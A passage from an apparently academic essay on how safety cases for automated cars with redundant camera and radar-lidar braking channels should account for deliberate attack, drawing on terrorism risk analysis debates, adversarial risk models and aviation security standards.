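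The result should be reported with the chance of success to which it applies, because in Gashi and colleagues' key-search model the multiplier ranges from 2 to 100 depending on that chance. Two other measurements would help explain the result: the fraction of attacks on the camera that also defeat the radar-lidar channel, which estimates f, and the time between a team's first and tenth successful attacks on the camera, which shows how quickly a team can produce more attacks once it has one. If f is small but later attacks take minutes, the manufacturer should not expect the attacker's effort to multiply.

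If every team fails, the test gives only a lower bound on the cost. Suppose 30 similar teams work independently, each with a budget of $1 million, and none defeats both channels. Another such team would succeed no more than about 10% of the time, at 95% confidence, by the formula for failure-free test driving. Showing a limit of 1% would take about 300 teams and $300 million. Such tests can show that an extra channel adds little, or that it adds a great deal against a given budget, but they cannot support a claim that an attack has only a one-in-a-million chance of success.

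The manufacturer would also have to repeat the tests when attackers get better tools. Results from teams that worked without AI in 2024 would be a poor guide to the effort an attack takes in 2026.

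## Can the choice to attack be given a probability?

An engineer who knows what an attack costs, or how often it works, still does not know whether anyone will try it. Littlewood and Strigini argued that probability can describe a deliberate act as a degree of belief, but such a number need not be useful. Analysts of terrorism risk have debated this in the most detail. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security ranked biological threats partly by experts' estimates of what terrorists would choose to do. A National Research Council committee criticised the method in 2008, and the dispute continued in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

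### The case for a probability of attack

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of such estimates. They start from a common formula:

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × loss

They agree that the first factor is the hardest to estimate. Experts struggle to say how likely a nuclear attack is in the next ten years. They find it easier to say whether one is more or less likely than an attack with radioactive material from a hospital, by comparing how difficult each would be.

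One objection is that intelligence about terrorists is too uncertain to express in numbers. Ezell and colleagues reply that governments already act on this intelligence, and that expressing it in words conceals the uncertainty. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". One of its authors, Sherman Kent, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers varied between 80 to 20 in favour and 80 to 20 against.

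Another objection is that attackers adapt to defences. Ezell and colleagues would estimate the probabilities given the current defences and revise them whenever the defences change. They argue that all probabilities depend on what we currently know, and that attackers do not differ fundamentally from nature or machines in this respect.

### An attacker who reads the ranking

Brown and Cox (2011) dispute that last step in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. An attacker can read a risk assessment and act on it, whereas what seismologists write has no effect on an earthquake.

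Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker sees the list. The attacker chooses the third, because the defender may have prepared for the top two and the bottom two will probably fail. If the experts then move the third attack to the top, the attacker switches to whichever attack is now in the middle, so no ranking the attacker can see will be right.

A less confident attacker might instead try whichever attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed. The ranking would then correctly predict the attacker's choice, even if the experts had ranked the attacks at random.

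The second factor in the formula also depends on the attacker. Brown and Cox imagine that the chance of success changes from day to day and that the attacker waits until it reaches some threshold. If the chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, an attacker who strikes on a random day succeeds half the time. One who waits for at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time and waits only ten days on average. Someone who wants to fool a car's camera could likewise wait for low sun.

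### Learning before choosing

Keeping the assessment secret would prevent the attacker from reading the ranking, but Brown and Cox give another example in which secrecy doesn't help. An attacker can carry out either plan A or plan B, and both sides know that A has a 30% chance of success and B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has not prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which would cut the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success, which the preparations don't affect.

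With no further information, the attacker chooses B. The defender should then prepare for B, which saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, compared with 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 for splitting the defence.

Now let the attacker find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which still has a 30% chance. The expected savings become:

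- preparing only for B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives
- splitting the defence: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives

Splitting is now better, because it also saves lives when the attacker turns to A.

The formula still works in this example if the probabilities are right. It gives an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 × 1,000,000 = 600,000 lives from B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 120,000 from A, and an analyst who used those figures would split the defence. The mistake is to put the probability of A at zero because B looks better today. Another easy mistake is to change the probability of B to 60% but keep the original 60% for its chance of success given an attack, which would put the loss at 360,000. If the attacker uses B only after learning that it will work, that chance of success is 100%.

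Brown and Cox accept that a defender can model what the attacker might learn, but they complain that expert estimates of attack probabilities usually leave this out. Ezell and Collins objected in a letter to the journal that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that an alternative method would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. I think both points are right, but the second does not show that an alternative method would work on real problems.

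### Choosing a defence without settling on one number

Brown and Cox's remedy is to list the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, which they call an uncertainty set. The defender then picks the option whose worst expected loss over that set is smallest, a form of robust optimisation. The table shows the expected deaths when this method is applied to their example. In the last row, an attacker who learns that both plans will work uses A.

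| What the attacker can learn first | Prepare for A | Prepare for B | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Worst case | 612,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the defence has the smallest worst-case loss of life, and the defender can choose it without knowing which row applies. But if the attacker can learn nothing, as in the first row, splitting loses twice as many lives as preparing for B.

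Leaving the last row aside, a defender who is willing to estimate r, the chance that the attacker can test B, could decide without using the worst case. Preparing for B gives 60,000 + 120,000r expected deaths, and splitting gives 120,000 + 24,000r. The two are equal at r = 62.5%, so the defender only has to judge whether r is above or below that. If experts put r at 10%, preparing for B is the better choice even if the true chance is five times as high. If their estimates range from 30% to 90%, the calculation does not show which option is better, and the worst case is a reasonable guide.

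### Misleading success rates

A large record of past attacks can also mislead. Brown and Cox present a hypothetical history of 2,111 attacks of two types, carried out by elite and ordinary attackers.

| Attackers | Type A: successes | Type B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

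Type B attacks work about twice as often as type A for both groups. They look harder in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against type A. If the new defences make every attacker switch to type B and the success rates in the table hold, the overall success rate rises from 29% to 49%.

The example is contrived. The 91% comes from only 11 attacks, and the example doesn't explain why elite attackers so rarely chose the method that worked better for them. Still, a car manufacturer could make the same mistake. If its records show that attacks on cameras succeed more often than attacks on radar, the people attacking cameras may have been more skilled.

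### Working out the attacker's decision

An analyst can also derive the probability from a model of the attacker's own choice, a middle course between asking experts for it and doing without it. Rios and Rios Insua set out such a method in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. Standard game theory also models both sides, but it usually assumes that each knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least that both assign them the same probabilities. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides hide what they know.

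Adversarial risk analysis takes the defender's side and treats the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain. In an invented example, the defender must decide whether to put undercover marshals on flights, and terrorists must decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing what the defender chose. The analysis goes as follows:

1. The defender describes, as ranges, how much the terrorists might value each outcome and how likely they might think a hijacking is to succeed, with or without marshals.
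2. A computer draws one value from each range and works out whether a terrorist with those values would attack.
3. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the share of draws in which the terrorist attacks becomes the attack probability.

The defender believes there is an 80% chance of facing one kind of terrorist, who attacks in 84% of draws, and a 20% chance of facing another, who attacks in 39%. The attack probability is therefore 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75.

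The terrorists' choice also depends on whether they expect marshals, so the defender has to model what they think the defender will do. That depends in turn on what they think the defender expects them to do. Rios and Rios Insua stop this regress when the defender has no more information to add. They then use a distribution that favours no answer and check whether the recommendation depends on it.

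The 75% is only as good as the ranges that went into it, but the decision may need much less. The defender scores outcomes from 0 to 100. With marshals, the expected score is 72 if the terrorists attack and 80 if they don't. Without marshals, it is 28 if they attack and 100 if they don't. If q is the attack probability, marshals are the better choice when

80 − 8q > 100 − 72q

which is true for any q above about 31%. Someone who distrusts the 75% may still be confident that the probability is above 31%. An engineer who wanted to add the attack risk to a car's accident rate would have no such threshold to rely on.

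### Planning for the attacker's best reply

In defender-attacker-defender models, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and picks an attack, and the defender responds. *Intelligent adversary risk analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) presents such a model for bioterrorism, with invented data. The model treats the attack as a decision, and its execution, detection and consequences as uncertain. According to Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley concluded that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can understate risks and change their ranking. They would keep ordinary probabilistic analysis for attackers' capabilities, the vulnerability of targets and the consequences of attacks.

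Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, go further and assume that the attacker will do as much expected damage as possible. In their example, the best investment for a budget of 3 leaves three possible attacks, which would do 6, 8 and 7 units of damage. It also pays for two emergency responses. The first reduces the damage from the second and third attacks by 1 unit each, and the second reduces the damage from the second attack by 2 units. The defender must divide effort between the two responses without knowing which attack has happened. An equal division reduces the damage from the second and third attacks to 6.5 units each, and any other division leaves one of them higher.

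The model also gives the attacker's best plan, which is to choose the second or third attack with probability 50% each. These probabilities are calculated rather than supplied by experts, and they make both emergency responses equally useful, so the defender cannot gain by favouring one. They do not predict what terrorists will do, but the guarantee of 6.5 units holds even if terrorists behave differently, provided that the damage estimates are right and the list of attacks is complete.

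### Budgets for chance and for strategy

How an organisation should spend money to reduce damage depends on whether it faces chance or an opponent. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved both problems for sites where each unit of spending reduces the damage by a fixed amount. The best policy against chance is to concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an opponent is to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. The common practice of proportional spending matches neither policy.

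For example, suppose two sites would suffer damage of $10 million and $8 million if struck. Each $1 million spent on a site reduces the damage there, by $1 million at the first site and $2 million at the second, and the budget is $5 million. In the fourth column, one site is struck at random, with both equally likely. In the last column, an attacker picks the site where the damage will be greater.

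| Policy | Spent on first site | Spent on second site | Average damage by chance | Damage by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against chance | $1m | $4m | $4.5m | $9m |
| Best against an attacker | $4m | $1m | $6m | $6m |
| In proportion to possible damage | $2.8m | $2.2m | $5.4m | $7.2m |

The policy that is best against chance removes all the damage at the second site, and an attacker would simply go to the first.

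How a manufacturer should divide its security budget between redundant channels depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants to cause unnecessary braking, which may require deceiving only one channel, the manufacturer should strengthen the weaker channel, as Golany and colleagues advise for sites. If the attacker wants the vehicle to miss braking when it should, which requires deceiving both channels, the manufacturer can do better by concentrating its spending on one channel, even if the other stays weak.

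### Naming the weaker channel

A redundancy calculation gives failure rates for each channel, and often the conditions in which each does badly. Publishing these figures can affect who attacks, when and how, although it does not affect how often connectors corrode. Suppose that a radar-lidar channel misses one obstacle in 10,000 overall and one in 50 in heavy rain. An attacker who can blind the camera and has read those figures will wait for heavy rain. The chance that the radar-lidar channel also misses the obstacle is then 200 times the published average.

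Defences can also reveal weaknesses. Rios and Rios Insua consider a defender who wants to keep a site's vulnerability secret but gives the attacker a clue by visibly protecting the site. Similarly, an attacker might start with no idea which of a car's two channels is weaker, but believe that manufacturers shield the weaker one 80% of the time. If a new model has a shield around its lidar, the attacker becomes 80% sure that the radar-lidar channel was the weaker one. The shield may protect the new cars, but older ones on the road don't have it.

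Keeping the figures secret only partly solves the problem, because regulators and independent assessors need them, and an attacker who can buy the car can test its channels at home. Publishing the figures may even deter attackers if it persuades them that they would fail, an effect with no counterpart in accident analysis.

Brown and Cox suggest that better-informed attackers may be less of a threat because they abandon plans that would have failed. They say the risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans. In that case, the chance of an attempt falls from 100% to 72%, but every attempt succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. Information reduces the danger only if what the attacker learns is discouraging enough.

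### Frequent crime and rare attackers

Whether data can supply an attack probability depends on the kind of attacker. Vandalism and theft are common enough to count, but the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that statistics stay valid only while the system stays the same. To use the counts for a new defence, a manufacturer would need records of both failed and successful attempts, the attackers' tools and apparent skill, and what they turned to after earlier defences changed. It could then check whether a new lock had reduced thefts or just moved them to another model.

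Capable attackers are rare, so there are very few attacks from which to estimate a probability. The National Academies report found 13 events involving radiological weapons in a large terrorism database. One person caused ten of them by posting envelopes of radioactive minerals to Japanese government offices over three days. The other three occurred over more than a decade in the United States and Europe. The 13 events are therefore evidence of at most four decisions to attack.

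A record without attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 100,000 cars go ten years without an attack, the formula for failure-free test driving gives an upper limit of three attacks per million car-years, at 95% confidence. But the formula doesn't allow for bursts, and one capable group could attack thousands of cars in an afternoon.

Forecasting models can hide the same problem. Ezell and Collins pointed to a US military programme for predicting political crises, whose standards included 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of the programme that found a crude model could come close to those standards using what had happened in the previous period and facts such as population size. A model that only repeats the previous period's outcome misses every new conflict. A manufacturer that predicted "no attack this month" every month might also score well until the first attack.

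Hired testers cannot show whether anyone wants to carry out an attack, so an analyst has to rely on intelligence and expert judgement. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2011) found no comprehensive analytical basis for listing a creative adversary's strategies or for giving them probabilities. It advised against trying to solve the problem with more precise numbers, but concluded that structured methods could still improve understanding of vulnerabilities and the use of resources.

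The National Academies also see value in comparing options even when the overall risk is very uncertain. A car manufacturer could use a range of attack probabilities to choose between a better lidar and a locked update server, if the same option were better across the range. But to claim that attacks will cause fewer than one crash in 10 million hours, it would need the probability itself. It has no data to support such a probability for rare, capable attackers, so it would do better to state which attackers the car must withstand, as is done for nuclear plants.

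## What a redundancy argument must state when attack is in scope

A manufacturer that has decided which attackers its car must withstand still has to connect that decision to its redundancy argument. Engineers call a safety case that takes attack into account "security-informed". In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) reworked the outline of a safety case for a single device, such as a medical infusion pump, and found that a significant portion of it had to address security explicitly. They also expected security to challenge the independence of safety barriers. But a case for one device does not show what should replace the claim that two channels fail independently. For a car whose camera channel and radar-lidar channel can each apply the brakes in an emergency, replacing that claim takes five steps.

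### Step 1: keep the accident claim and name its conditions

Suppose each channel fails in one driving hour out of 10,000, the rate in Weast's example. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. With a β of 5%, the probability is

0.05 × 0.0001 + (0.95 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.000005,

or about 5 in a million, which is once in 200,000 hours. The manufacturer therefore has to justify its β before it considers attack at all. To reach Weast's target of 10 million hours, β could be no more than 0.09%, whereas the lowest value for sensors in IEC 61508 is 1%.

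The claim must also name the demand distribution behind the figure. "Both channels fail together no more than once in 100 million hours" is defensible only if the claim also states the roads, speeds and weather in which the manufacturer measured the failures, and the condition that nobody was trying to cause them. Werling and colleagues give the example of a traffic-jam system that drives on German motorways by day and night, and in tunnels, but requires the driver to take over in rain and before roadworks. Such limits also restrict an attacker. If an attacker waits for heavy rain because it weakens the radar-lidar channel, a human will be driving, provided the car has detected the rain.

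Other claims in the safety case may need a similar condition. In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, Bandur, Lawford and colleagues (2023) show how to find them, using a safety case for a fast-food coffee cup. They went through it level by level and marked everything that malicious intent could falsify, such as the assumption that the cup contains no toxic material. In the car's safety case, the claim that the channels fail independently would get the same mark.

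Bandur and colleagues first put security claims beside the safety claims, but this duplicated material and made it harder to see how the two interacted. They preferred to rewrite each safety claim to cover both. For example, a weekly check on how the cups were stored became a check by at least two people for damage and tampering, with a record that nobody can alter. A car manufacturer can likewise rewrite its claim about physical separation to say that neither a fault nor a saboteur can cut both channels' cables in one place. It cannot extend its failure rate claim to cover sabotage, because test drives in ordinary traffic provide no evidence about it.

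### Step 2: work out how few attacks would overturn the figure

Let a be the number of attempted attacks per driving hour, and s the chance that an attempt makes both channels fail. Attacks then add a × s joint failures per hour. They double the accident figure when

a = accident figure / s

If s is 90%, an illustrative value, one attempt per 90 million driving hours doubles the independent figure of one failure in 100 million hours. A fleet of a million cars, each driven two hours a day, covers 2 million hours a day, so that is one attempt every 45 days across the fleet. The last three columns of the table below give the number of attempts that would double each figure.

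| Accident figure per hour | Joint failures by accident | If 90% of attempts succeed | If 10% succeed | If 1% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (independent) | One every 50 days | One every 45 days | One every 5 days | 2 a day |
| 5 in a million (β = 5%) | 10 a day | 11 a day | 100 a day | 1,000 a day |

The lower the β estimated from accidents, the fewer attacks it takes to make it misleading. It takes 11 attempts a day to double β only because accidents already cause ten joint failures a day.

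An attempt here means one car meeting one attack. If 20 of these cars pass an altered traffic cone before somebody removes it, that counts as 20 attempts.

A few months without an attempt would not show that attempts are rarer than the break-even rate of one per 90 million hours, because attacks can come in bursts. If somebody published a method and 100 people tried it in one weekend, that would equal 12 years of attempts at that rate.

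### Step 3: write down the adversary model

Bloomfield and colleagues say that safety cases often leave the system's environment implicit. When attack is in scope, they want the case to describe the attackers, their resources, and any outside protection it relies on. The following invented entries show what the adversary model for the braking function might contain.

| The attacker | Example |
|---|---|
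| wants | to make the car hit an obstacle, or brake hard in fast traffic |
| knows | both channels' software, from a car bought second-hand, and their published failure rates |
| can reach | objects on or beside a public road, and light, laser and radio signals aimed at the car, but not the update server |
| can spend | $1 million and six months in private, then 20 attempts on cars in traffic |

Every exclusion needs support elsewhere in the safety case. If the argument assumes that the attacker cannot reach the update server, the case must show why. If the model assumes that the attacker has no copy of the software, the car's safety depends on keeping the software secret. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore suggest a claim that the system does not leak information that unacceptably raises the risk of a successful attack. They have the same concern about details of the project and its development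 tools, which could also help an attacker.

They distinguish resilience to the threats a design must withstand from resilience to threats beyond those. The second group includes known threats that designers dismissed as incredible and threats nobody has thought of. A manufacturer cannot list the unknown threats, but it can list the known ones it has left out and name whoever is responsible for them.

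No existing document supplies a complete model, because each leaves out different attacks. UL 4600 is a US standard for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, its scope includes physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, but leaves out the details of information security, apart from requiring a security plan and listing some points specific to autonomous vehicles. Design teams are expected to add to its lists, so a team could add the question of whether one attack defeats both channels.

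Aviation guidance draws nearly the opposite boundary. RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (DO-356A, 2018) covers malware and forged data but excludes electromagnetic disturbance. It also excludes physical attacks, which other aviation rules address. A car manufacturer that borrowed this definition would leave out both a panel that hides an obstacle and a transmitter that jams the radar.

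### Step 4: show one of four things for every hazardous combination

The manufacturer next lists every set of channels whose joint failure is hazardous. For a missed obstacle, the set is the camera channel and the radar-lidar channel. For unnecessary braking, each channel is a set by itself, because either can apply the brakes. Any part that both channels need, such as the brake controller, also forms a set of one. In a 2-out-of-3 system, each of the three pairs of channels is a set.

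The list may be incomplete. Bandur and colleagues recommend that a second, independent team of experts look for anything the first team missed. If the second team finds nothing, the safety case can record its effort as evidence that the list is complete, though not as proof.

For each set, and each kind of attack in the adversary model, the manufacturer must then establish at least one of four claims.

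| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| No input within reach defeats every channel in the set | A proof, for a stated class of attack, that one channel works wherever the other fails | One repeatable attack in that class |
| Defeating them all costs more than the attacker's budget | Skilled testers who have the attacker's knowledge and access, and fail after spending the budget | A cheaper method, or a route the testers did not try |
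| One channel stays out of the attacker's reach | Separate sensors, processing, power and updates, and tests showing that this channel is good enough alone | A shared part, or a scene that this channel handles badly |
| The car detects the attack and reaches a safe state in time | Tests of detection and stopping against the attacks in the model | An attack that leaves the sensors in agreement, or a stop in a dangerous place |

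The evidence column omits low failure rates and independence because neither shows that the common failure region is empty or hard to find.

Different attacks on the same pair may call for different claims. If an attack only dazzles the camera, the manufacturer can argue that it does not affect the radar-lidar channel, but only for scenes that this channel handles correctly alone. Against a malicious software update, the manufacturer could give each channel its own server and signing key, as long as one stolen password does not give access to both sets.

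An altered object is harder to deal with because it can affect every sensor. Cao and colleagues' cone and Zhu and colleagues' panels show that such objects exist, at least for the software they tested. The manufacturer would have to show that making one for its own car costs more than the budget, or that the car detects it in time. If it can show neither, it has to change the design, narrow the claim, or ask the regulator to accept a gap disclosed in the safety case.

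Aviation has a method for judging how hard an attack is. *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), defines risk by combining the severity of an attack's effects with the difficulty of carrying it out. Applicants check their protections by analysis, robustness testing, inspection, review and, where necessary, tests from a potential adversary's perspective. *Pen testing avionics under ED-203A*, by the security firm Pen Test Partners, describes how ED-203A, the European equivalent of DO-356A, rates protection from 0 to 30 based on the preparation an attack requires, when it is possible, and the skill and tools it takes.

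Such a rating helps engineers rank attacks, but it is not measured in money or trials. The car manufacturer would still need testers to show that an attack exceeds the budget in its model. It also could not assume that two channels rated 10 form a pair rated 20, because one method might defeat both.

How early a car must detect an attack depends on its speed. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared from 50 kilometres per hour stops in about 16 metres. If it is 40 metres from a hidden obstacle, it has 24 metres, or 1.7 seconds, to recognise the attack and begin braking. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, no sensor detected the parked car until it was within 15 metres. At 50 kilometres per hour, that would be too late to stop even if the brakes responded at once.

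A stationary car is not always safe, either. According to guidance from the University of York, an attacker could feed false data to an automated vehicle to trigger its emergency brake at a chosen moment, and stopping in the centre of a junction could be hazardous.

### Objections that begin with "unless"

Reviewers test a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might not hold. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters collected from six safety arguments in ten papers into seven categories. It lists 18 kinds of logical fallacy but only one kind of adversarial defeater, malicious intent, and leaves a finer division to specialised lists of attacks.

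One of their examples shows why a reviewer must consider malicious intent separately from missing redundancy. The claim is that a ground station will keep control of a small drone within its transmitter's range. It fails if an electrical short damages the only transmitter or if somebody jams the signal. A second transmitter on the same frequency would protect against the short but not the jamming, so a reviewer who stopped at "add a backup" would leave the drone open to attack.

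Bandur and colleagues argue that protection against inadvertent behaviour is not sufficient against malicious behaviour. For example, a lid can prevent a spill when somebody knocks over a coffee cup, but a malicious person could damage the lid in a way the next user would not notice.

A reviewer of the car's safety case can raise the same kind of objection to each claim in step 4. The radar-lidar channel may be within the attacker's reach if its supplier also writes the camera software, and the attack may cost less than $1 million if somebody has already published the method. A manufacturer that replies only that nobody has yet attacked its cars is arguing from ignorance, one of Gohar and colleagues' 18 fallacies.

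### Step 5: say when the argument lapses

Bloomfield and colleagues split their top claim into two parts, that the device is acceptable now and that it will remain so. Safety engineers already plan for worn parts and changed surroundings. When attack is in scope, protection also weakens as attackers and their tools improve, which may shorten the useful life of installed equipment. The car's safety case should therefore list the events after which it must be reopened.

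| Event | What the manufacturer must check again |
|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a new attack method or a cheaper tool | The adversary model, and every claim about cost |
| The channels come to share a supplier, a software library or a server | The list of hazardous sets, and every claim that one channel is out of reach |
| Either channel receives a software update | The accident figure, and all the tests of cost and detection |
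| The fleet grows, or begins to drive in new places | The break-even rate and the demand distribution |
| A car fails for no obvious reason | Whether somebody caused the failure |

Fleet growth matters because the break-even rate is per driving hour. With five million cars instead of one million, one attempt every nine days would double the independent figure.

Changes in supply are easy to miss because engineers evaluate one example of a device and assume that the supplier delivers equivalent ones. Bloomfield and colleagues call this claim of equivalence particularly significant for security, and say it can be tricky to support when a digital system has undergone "small" changes. In aviation, EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), which replaced the European equivalent of DO-326A, adds a questionnaire for assessing the security impact of a change.

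EASA also asks manufacturers to consider whether an attack caused each occurrence that an operator reports. The engineers who investigated the first shutdown at the Saudi refinery did not consider this possibility. If attackers target cars at a known place, a manufacturer can temporarily deactivate the system on that stretch of road, as BMW's framework allows for other unexpected conditions.

Some events can weaken a redundancy argument without the manufacturer knowing. An attacker may find a cheaper method and keep it secret, or two suppliers may start using the same AI model without telling their customers. A fixed expiry date for the argument would at least force the manufacturer to repeat its tests when nobody has reported a problem.

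### How far aviation has gone

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concluded in its proposed regulation *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) that its existing safety rules, including its main rule on the safety of aircraft systems, do not adequately address attacks on connected aircraft. Since the Boeing 787, the agency has filled the gap by writing special security conditions for each new airliner design. It issued 68 sets of them between 2013 and 2022.

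The proposal would make these conditions a permanent rule. Manufacturers would have to assess how severe an attack's effects could be and how likely someone is to exploit each weakness. They would have to examine systems both separately and in relation to one another, because an attack can spread between them. This is close to asking whether one attack can defeat several channels, although the proposal covers only electronic attacks. EASA adopted equivalent requirements in 2020. The US rule was still unfinished in June 2026, when Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that the FAA had not yet sent a final version for White House review.

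Under the aviation standards, security engineers work in parallel with safety engineers. *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (Blecken, Hintze and God, 2024) explains that the standards assign security assurance levels, which determine how many security objectives a developer must satisfy. Bandur and colleagues' experience with separate claims suggests that each team may overlook how its work affects the other's. Blecken and colleagues focus instead on the gap between the security analysis of a whole system and the detailed design of its software.

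The standards have also needed explanation, and Papageorgiou (2026), in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*, describes a new document that answers the industry's frequent questions about applying them. Other industries have had less guidance. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the SCSC, a British association of safety practitioners, offers a framework for a joint safety and security argument because little had been written on how to structure one.

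### The lack of a single risk figure

Critics can object that the five steps produce an accident figure and claims about attack, which nobody can combine into one number. Regulators and buyers want to know whether the car is safer than a human driver. BMW's framework requires its system to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do, at each level of severity and with a margin. A manufacturer cannot show that it meets this criterion for all causes if it has no rate for attacks.

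Tantawy and colleagues do produce a single figure for industrial plants, and their method allows for dependence between layers of protection. Let b be the probability that an attacker breaks into the control system, s the probability of breaking directly into the safety system, and x the probability of getting from the control system to the safety system. If the attacker cannot go the other way,

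P(both compromised) = b × (s + (1−s)x)

For b = 10%, s = 1% and x = 50%, the formula gives 5%, whereas multiplying b by s gives 0.1%. The formula therefore corrects the independence error, but the values of b and s must still include the chance that somebody attacks at all. Tantawy and colleagues would estimate b and s by mapping the possible routes and running penetration tests, but such tests measure only how often attempts succeed.

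A manufacturer can instead give the total as a function of the attack rate:

total = accident figure + a × s

For the fleet of a million cars, with the independent accident figure and s = 90%, one attempt a year gives one joint failure in 89 million hours. Weekly attempts give one joint failure in 13 million hours, and daily attempts give one in 2.2 million. The car meets Weast's target of 10 million hours if attempts come no more than once every five days. A regulator who approves the car on that basis knows that the decision depends on the assumed attempt rate.

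Regulators also make decisions without combining all the evidence into a single figure. They already accept a failure rate for hardware alongside evidence of good process for software. They could likewise require both an acceptable accident figure and an established claim for every hazardous set. EASA judges each threat by how severe its effects would be and how difficult it would be to carry out. The acceptable risk depends on the aircraft, so EASA may accept a risk for a large helicopter that it would reject for a large aeroplane.

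This reply does not help a manufacturer decide whether spending its next $1 million on a better lidar or on a better-protected update server would save more lives. British safety law often requires companies to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means comparing the cost of each further precaution with the risk it would remove. Bloomfield and colleagues expected that showing that security risks meet this standard would be "problematical", and the break-even calculation does not solve that problem.
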